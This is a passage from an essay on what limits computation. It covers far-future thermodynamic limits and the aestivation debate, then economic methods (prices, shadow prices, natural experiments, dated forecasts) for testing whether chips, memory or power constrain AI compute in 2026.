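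A civilisation with a finite memory can perform only a finite number of different computations before it starts to repeat itself, even if it uses reversible computers, which don't have to erase bits. It also needs to erase old memories to make room for new ones. Krauss and Starkman consider both erasing memories and observing the world unavoidable parts of consciousness.

*The Beginning and the End* (2013) says Dyson responded by replacing digital computers with analogue ones, which he thought could save his main argument. It adds that the scheme still fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. On present evidence, then, a civilisation could make its energy last an immense time, but not for ever.

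### Whether it pays to wait

Even with a minimum temperature, waiting could seem to allow far more computation. The background radiation of the universe is now at about 3 kelvin, roughly 1e30 times the final temperature. Sandberg and colleagues therefore argue that a joule saved until the universe cools to that temperature could erase about 1e30 times as many bits as a joule used now. They calculate that the mass-energy of Earth alone would allow more computation then than burning the whole observable universe would now.

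They use this to explain why we see no aliens. Advanced civilisations may have taken control of their surroundings long ago and then gone to sleep until the universe gets colder. This idea is called the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers. It requires civilisations to be able to guard their territory, agree to wait, and keep out of sight. They would not need to switch off the stars, because a star loses less than a thousandth of its mass as light over its lifetime.

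The full gain of 1e30 is unrealistic, as the paper's examples show. A civilisation's computers warm it above the background, so it has to work slowly to stay cold. For a given surface area, its temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it uses. Using a ten-thousandth of the power cuts the temperature to a tenth and lets the same energy erase ten times as many bits. The next table uses the paper's example of a civilisation 326 million light-years wide that uses up the ordinary matter of a supercluster, a huge group of galaxies.

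| Way of using the energy | Temperature (kelvin) | Power (watts) | Bits erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| At today's background temperature | 3 | not specified | 6e84 |
| Over 1e33 years, in case protons decay | 7.6e-6 | 5.7e21 | 2e90 |
| At a temperature practical for matter made of atoms | 1e-8 | 1e10 | 2e93 |
| Close to the final temperature | 1e-30 | about 1e-75 | 2e115 |

The first row is calculated from the same formula. For the second, the paper gives 1e80 erasures, but the temperature and power it uses imply about 2e90. If the matter decays within 1e33 years, waiting multiplies the result by only about 400,000. Without that deadline, the realistic design in the third row gains a factor of 300 million. The last row gets close to the full 1e30, but the civilisation would have to wait about 100 quadrillion years after each erased bit. Time and surface area, as well as energy, would determine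 how much of the possible gain it got.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) reply in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that there is no reason to wait yet. Erasing a bit moves disorder, or entropy, somewhere else. Sandberg and colleagues assume that it has to go into the background radiation, which does take less energy when the background is colder. But today's universe is full of matter that can still take up entropy, because its parts are at different temperatures or out of balance in other ways.

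Suppose a civilisation owns a hot rock and a cold one. An engine between them can use the flow of heat to erase bits, putting their entropy into the cold rock, until both rocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends only on how far the rocks were from equilibrium at the start. The background radiation doesn't affect this number, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting for it to cool. Using an ideal engine now also wouldn't reduce the benefit of a colder future, because all the entropy would stay in matter the civilisation controlled.

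Waiting does pay once the rocks have reached the same temperature. Then only the difference between them and the background is left to exploit. Bennett and colleagues show that the number of bits one can erase is proportional to

R − 1 − ln R,

where R is the rocks' temperature divided by that of the background. If the civilisation uses the difference every time the background temperature halves, each round contributes 0.31, and ten rounds contribute about 3. If it waits until the background is 1,024 times colder and then uses the difference once, it gets 1,016. In this situation, patience is worth a great deal.

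Even then, a civilisation could postpone the wait by trapping some of the background radiation in a large, insulated box. As the universe outside cooled, the box would become another warm body the civilisation could use. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation has reason to sleep only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up the differences within it. They warn that their model leaves out some effects of the expanding universe that could undermine both sides' arguments.

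Their reply makes aestivation a poor explanation for the absence of visible aliens, since a civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible would collect matter rather than sleep. It would also have a reason to hurry, because in about 100 billion years the expansion of the universe will probably have separated our local group of galaxies from the rest of the Virgo supercluster. After that, a civilisation here could never collect matter outside the group that it had not already reached.

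## How to test which resource is the limit

We can't yet observe the limits a civilisation would meet in the far future, but we can look up what companies paid for chips, memory and electricity in 2026. Economists use such evidence in growth diagnostics, a method for finding what holds back a country's growth. Its central rule, as Santos and Hani explain in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, is that the most binding constraint is the obstacle whose removal would add most to growth. This depends on the other obstacles, so a country may have bad schools and still gain little from better ones if its graduates can't find work. In the same way, a shortage of electricity does not prove that electricity limits AI, because memory may be scarcer still.

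*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) offers a way of thinking about the problem instead of step-by-step instructions. This approach also suits AI, where every kind of evidence can mislead.

### Prices in 2025 and 2026

An input that limits output usually sells for more than it costs to produce, because buyers compete for a limited supply. Stanford University's teaching page applies this to profits, explaining that companies in the scarcest layer of the supply chain can charge the most, as Nvidia did when chips were short.

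| Price | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 for an hour, one-year contract | $1.70 in October 2025 | $2.35 in March 2026 | up 38% |
| Newest chips for an hour, median posted price | $2.12 in October 2024 | $5.45 in November 2026 | 2.6-fold |
| Ordinary memory, contract price | third quarter of 2025 | first quarter of 2026 | nearly threefold |
| Generating capacity in PJM, per megawatt-day | $28.92 for 2024/25 | $325 for 2028/29 | 11-fold |

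The H100 prices come from SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and the prices of the newest chips come from Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026). The memory figure combines two forecasts by the research firm TrendForce. SemiMedia's *DRAM prices set to climb in Q4 as HBM demand tightens supply* (2025) reported the first, a rise of 45 to 50% in one quarter. The second, a rise of 90 to 95% in the next quarter, comes from TrendForce's *1Q26 Memory Price Outlook Sharply Upgraded as QoQ Increases Hit Record Highs* (2026). The electricity prices come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). In these auctions, PJM pays power stations to be available in a later year.

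We can't rank the shortages by these percentages. At $325 per megawatt-day, capacity adds about 2 cents an hour to the cost of running an H100, so even an elevenfold rise in the capacity price explains almost none of the 65-cent increase in the H100's rental price.

That increase is a clear sign of scarcity, because the chips already existed and their production cost could not have risen. But the rent covers a running chip in a building with power and cooling, so it rises if any of these is short. If only chips were short, empty halls with power would be cheap to rent, whereas a shortage of power alone would leave chips idle and cheap to buy. Neither seems to have been cheap in early 2026, when SemiAnalysis reported simultaneous jumps in the prices of memory, rented data-centre space and gas turbines.

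Land prices need to be split in a similar way. When a plot with a grid connection costs far more than the field next to it, the difference is the price of the connection, and only the price of the field measures a shortage of space.

For memory, SemiAnalysis also describes how the price affected rentals. Server makers raised their prices by much more than the extra cost of memory, and some operators then delayed or abandoned new clusters. Memory prices rose more slowly later in 2026, partly because buyers of memory for phones and personal computers were reaching the limit of what they could afford. But the market was still extremely tight, and TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast that prices would rise another 13 to 18% in the third quarter.

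The choice of price series also matters. In mid-October 2026 an H100 cost $2.74 an hour to rent in completed transactions, but the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Short periods can also mislead, because a sudden rise in demand can make an input scarce without any change in its supply. The investor Tomasz Tunguz notes that the price of renting a B200 chip rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks that spring, and that such jumps came around the release of new AI models.

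### Caps and contracts that hide a shortage

PJM's price cannot rise above a cap that the federal regulator approved. In July 2026 the price hit the cap, and the cap was 2.5% lower than in the auction before. PJM calculated that without a cap, assuming that power stations made the same offers, the price would have risen from $530 to $555 in most of the region and to $777 in the zone around Chicago. Anyone who looked only at the official price would have concluded that the shortage had eased slightly.

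Long contracts have a similar effect. TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) reports that several American cloud companies have multi-year agreements that limit how much memory suppliers can raise prices for them. Most AI chips are also rented under contracts whose terms rarely become public.

Sellers who don't raise the price enough have to ration in other ways. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, raised its prices by 20% and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three, according to Tunguz (2026). NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* reports that the wait for an electrical transformer has grown from 2–2.5 years to 4–5 years. Researchers measuring scarcity should therefore record waiting times and contract lengths along with prices.

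Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. That is more than $5 million per megawatt, while a year of capacity at PJM's auction price costs about $119,000 per megawatt. The gap is so large because nobody can buy an earlier grid connection in the auction. Electricity prices can therefore be modest even when there is a severe shortage of sites with power.

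### A hall with three constraints

A company can calculate its own shadow prices because it knows what resources it has and what each use of them earns. Suppose a data hall has 50,000 chips that can either train models or serve customers. Training earns more per chip but uses more power, while serving uses air-cooled racks and needs more floor space. The numbers are invented, but the power per chip is close to the 2.1 kilowatts that SemiAnalysis' figures imply for Nvidia's GB300.

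| | 1,000 chips in training | 1,000 chips in serving | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings per hour, after running costs | $5,000 | $4,000 | |
| Power | 2 MW | 1.5 MW | 90 MW |
| Floor space | 100 m² | 150 m² | 7,000 m² |

Let T and S be the thousands of chips in training and in serving. The company wants to make 5T + 4S as large as possible while keeping to three limits:

T + S ≤ 50 (chips)
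2T + 1.5S ≤ 90 (power)
100T + 150S ≤ 7,000 (floor space)

The best plan is T = 30 and S = 20. It earns $230,000 an hour, uses all the chips and all the power, and leaves 1,000 square metres empty. Floor space therefore has a shadow price of zero. To find the other two, let c be the value of 1,000 more chips and p the value of one more megawatt, both in thousands of dollars an hour. At the best plan, each use earns exactly what its scarce inputs are worth:

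c + 2p = 5
c + 1.5p = 4

Subtracting one equation from the other gives p = 2 and c = 1. One more megawatt is worth $2,000 an hour, and one more chip is worth $1 an hour. All the chips are already running, so the extra megawatt lets the company move 2,000 of them from serving to training.

To find the tighter limit, the company should compare what a dollar buys when spent on power and on chips. Power's larger shadow price doesn't settle the question, because it is measured per megawatt and the other is measured per chip. If a GB300 costs about $56,000, a megawatt is the better purchase as long as it costs less than 2,000 chips, or about $111 million.

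If the hall had only 5,400 square metres, the best plan would put 36,000 chips in training and 12,000 in serving. The other 2,000 would stand idle, so the shadow price of a chip would fall to zero. An extra megawatt would be worth $2,333 an hour and an extra square metre $3.33.

### Chips without power, and power without chips

In the smaller hall, either more power or more floor space would bring some of the 2,000 unplugged chips into use. Idle chips show that chips aren't the limit in that hall at that moment, but they don't show which other input is missing. Likewise, unused connected power rules out power as the limit but doesn't prove that chips are short, because the building may be unfinished.

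A stock of unused chips can also be normal, as Amazon's racks in warehouses may be. A useful count would compare only the chips still unused three months after delivery with the power still unused three months after connection.

Large amounts of chips and power could sit unused at the same time. One company may have chips in a warehouse while another, a thousand kilometres away, has an empty hall with power. A sale between the two would then help more than additional chips or power. Santos and Hani make a similar distinction between a country that lacks skills and one whose firms can't reach the skilled people it has.

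Markets had few spare chips and little spare power capacity in 2026. SemiAnalysis found in March that customers had taken all the chips providers offer for rent on demand. Providers seldom change on-demand prices, so the share of chips in use is a better sign of demand than the price. In July, the grid operator PJM accepted 99% of the capacity on offer, and it would have bought only 77 megawatts more without the price cap.

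### When a rule or an accident changes supply

Prices and stocks can show that a resource is scarce. To find out whether computing depends on it, a researcher has to see what happens when the supply changes. When Qatar's helium supply was lost, AI chip production kept growing, so helium was not the limit.

The utility AEP Ohio paused new data-centre connections because its grid couldn't take the load, according to NYU DRI. This pause offers a possible way to test whether electricity is the limit. One could count the computing capacity switched on each quarter in AEP Ohio's area and in a region that had grown at the same pace but had no pause. The comparison would have to run for years because sites that already had a connection would keep building.

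Economists call this method difference in differences, but it could give the wrong answer here. Suppose the pause stops Ohio from adding 200 megawatts of data centres. If power is short everywhere, the other region has no spare power for the chips meant for Ohio, so the gap between the regions widens by 200 megawatts. If chips are the limit, companies send them to the other region, which gains 200 megawatts, so the gap widens by 400. The pause would therefore seem to reduce computing twice as much in the case where it did not reduce the total at all.

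The researcher has to add the regions together as well as compare them. But 200 megawatts would hardly be visible in an industry that adds about 6 gigawatts a quarter, so it would be better to follow the companies whose projects the pause stopped. Pauses are also flawed experiments because utilities impose them where power is already short. Accidents are better because they are less likely to happen where an input is scarcest.

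Adding supply can also test which resource is the limit. PJM (2026) announced in July that it would seek approval for a "connect and manage" rule, under which large data centres could connect if they agreed to use less power when the grid was short of supply. Sites that accept these terms should soon fill with running chips if power is the limit, but if chips are the limit, the racks will arrive no sooner.

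### Making one input free

Instead of relying on an accident, a researcher can use a model to make one input free and calculate how much output grows, as Binder did with energy in his robot economy. In the 7,000-square-metre hall, free power would raise earnings from $230,000 an hour to $250,000, because all the chips could train. Unlimited chips would raise earnings only to about $233,000, and more floor space would add nothing.

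With both free power and free chips, the company could fill the hall with 70,000 chips in training and earn $350,000 an hour. That is $120,000 more, although the separate gains add up to only $23,000. When two inputs limit growth at the same time, changing one at a time can badly understate the gain from expanding both.

The Carnegie Endowment also uses a model to estimate the cost of delay, and concludes that getting power quickly matters more than cheap energy or tax breaks. This helps a government choose between these policies, but it doesn't settle whether power is the limit on AI as a whole, because a model can only be used to compare the inputs it includes. For example, a model that assumes chips are always available can't show that chips are the limit.

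### Shortages that investment removes

Companies see the same shortages as researchers and spend money to end them. The shortage of chip packaging eased this way before anybody could study it for long. If investors predicted every shortage perfectly, all inputs would grow in step and none would show a large premium, even though all were fully used. Steady prices therefore don't prove that nothing is limiting growth.

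Chip rental prices fell before they rose. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) cites an index in which renting an H100 cost $3.06 an hour in September 2024 and $2.36 in June 2025. Someone who applied the price test that summer would have concluded that the chip shortage was ending. Within a year, chips were nearly impossible to find for rent.

In other cases the investment does not come. By PJM's figures, total capacity, including imports and customers who can cut their use, was 202 gigawatts for both 2024/25 and 2028/29, despite the elevenfold rise in price. One reason is that PJM held the latest auction only 23 months before the delivery year instead of the usual three years or more, which leaves little time to build a power station. In July 2025, PJM (2025) announced that supply was responding to the price signal, but the next two auctions were the first in which the whole region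 fell short of its reliability requirement.

Suppliers may also doubt that the demand will last. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* explains that a factory for turbines or transformers needs decades of orders to pay for itself. Turbine makers expanded in the early 2000s to meet a boom in electricity demand, but the boom collapsed and the overcapacity almost bankrupted them. A shortage can last for years because manufacturers are cautious, even when nothing physical prevents them from building more.

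People who sell the scarce good have the opposite bias. In 1999 the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020, which was far too high. SemiAnalysis has unusually detailed knowledge of chip rentals, but it sells price data and helps customers find chips to rent, so it may benefit when buyers fear a shortage. Such sources often know the market best, but their figures are most useful when somebody without a stake can check them.

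### Forecasts with a date and a number

Claims about the limit are hard to check without a number and a date. CSIS's *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* states that power is now the binding constraint on AI progress, but supporters of that view could explain almost any later growth by saying that growth would have been faster with more power. The date matters because forecasts can change within weeks. On 29 October 2025, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* raised its forecast for that quarter's increase in memory prices from 8–13% to 18–23%. Four weeks later, the forecast was 45–50%.

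Three forecasts could separate the two main positions by 2030.

| What to measure | If power is the limit | If chips and memory are the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, from late 2026 to late 2029 | grows about 4-fold | grows at least 8-fold |
| Prices from late 2026 to late 2028 | memory falls by half, B300 rentals by less than a third | both fall by half, or neither does |
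| PJM's auction for 2030/31 | above $500 per megawatt-day | below $300, with enough capacity |

The fourfold figure assumes that power grows by 15% a year, as in Stanford University's example, and that chips do 40% more work per watt each year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of new chips now grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in three years. Companies would be unlikely to buy enough chips for half that growth if they had nowhere to run them. Slow growth would be harder to interpret because a worse memory shortage or weak demand could also cause it, so one would also have to look at prices.

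The second forecast depends on memory makers expanding. If memory becomes cheap and rental prices for chips stay high, something other than memory must be scarce, most likely data centers with power. A B300 that lost its value evenly over six years would lose a third of it in two, so a fall of a third in its rental price over that time would only reflect its age. Older chips have recently done better than that. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H200 rental prices had risen by 160% since January 2026. S&P Global Energy has announced daily rental prices for the B300 and three other chips, which could provide the data for this test.

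The auction would test only one region, but an important one. PJM's price cap covers four auctions, the last due in December 2026 for delivery in 2029/30. The auction for 2030/31 should be the first without the cap, unless officials extend it. If they do, one could use the simulated uncapped price, as long as PJM keeps publishing it.

### Cases that only models can reach

None of this helps with an economy of robots or a Dyson swarm, which have no prices or warehouses to inspect. For such cases, Epoch AI's July 2026 case for exploratory engineering proposes that researchers choose one technology and define it precisely. They would then state what AI systems they assume, including their number, their speed and the machines they control, and estimate how long these systems would need to develop the technology or what resources they would use. Epoch AI considers this better than arguing from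 the growth of fruit flies, because a fly's doubling time may have little to do with a factory's.

Critics reply that the future is too uncertain for such work. Besides Tsiolkovsky's rockets, Epoch AI cites Arthur C. Clarke, who described about 19 years in advance how three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio and telephone signals around nearly the whole world. Tsiolkovsky's case is closer to our question because he identified a limit, by calculating that gunpowder exhaust would leave a rocket too slowly to lift it out of Earth's gravity. But that calculation wasn't enough to predict when anyone would build a liquid-fuel rocket, and we can't judge from two chosen successes how often such studies fail.

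It may also be impossible to predict what minds much more capable than ours would do, but Epoch AI argues that we can base estimates on less capable ones. If a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. This argument can't show that a technology is out of reach, because smarter systems might succeed where human-level ones fail.

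A sound design can show that a resource need not stop growth at a certain point, as Binder's thin solar panels would for energy if somebody could make them. But if a design runs short of copper, copper may still not be the limit, because another design might use aluminium. Proving that nobody can get past a limit requires a law of physics, such as the one that keeps signals from travelling faster than light.

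Mistakes in designs that nobody builds can go uncorrected for decades. Sandberg gave his planet-sized computer a billion times too many nodes, but correcting the number doesn't change which resource limits it. The order in which resources become limits can therefore be more reliable than the numbers behind it. One can test this by working out how wrong a guess would have to be to reverse the order.

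In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to take Mercury apart, time limits growth more than energy does, and this would still be true if they had overestimated the five-year delay by a factor of 200. In Binder's solar economy, energy is the first limit, but time would be if the delay were 12 times as long, and some of the building times he used to estimate the delay are guesses. The order of time and energy is therefore more certain for the Mercury project, even though it is much further off.
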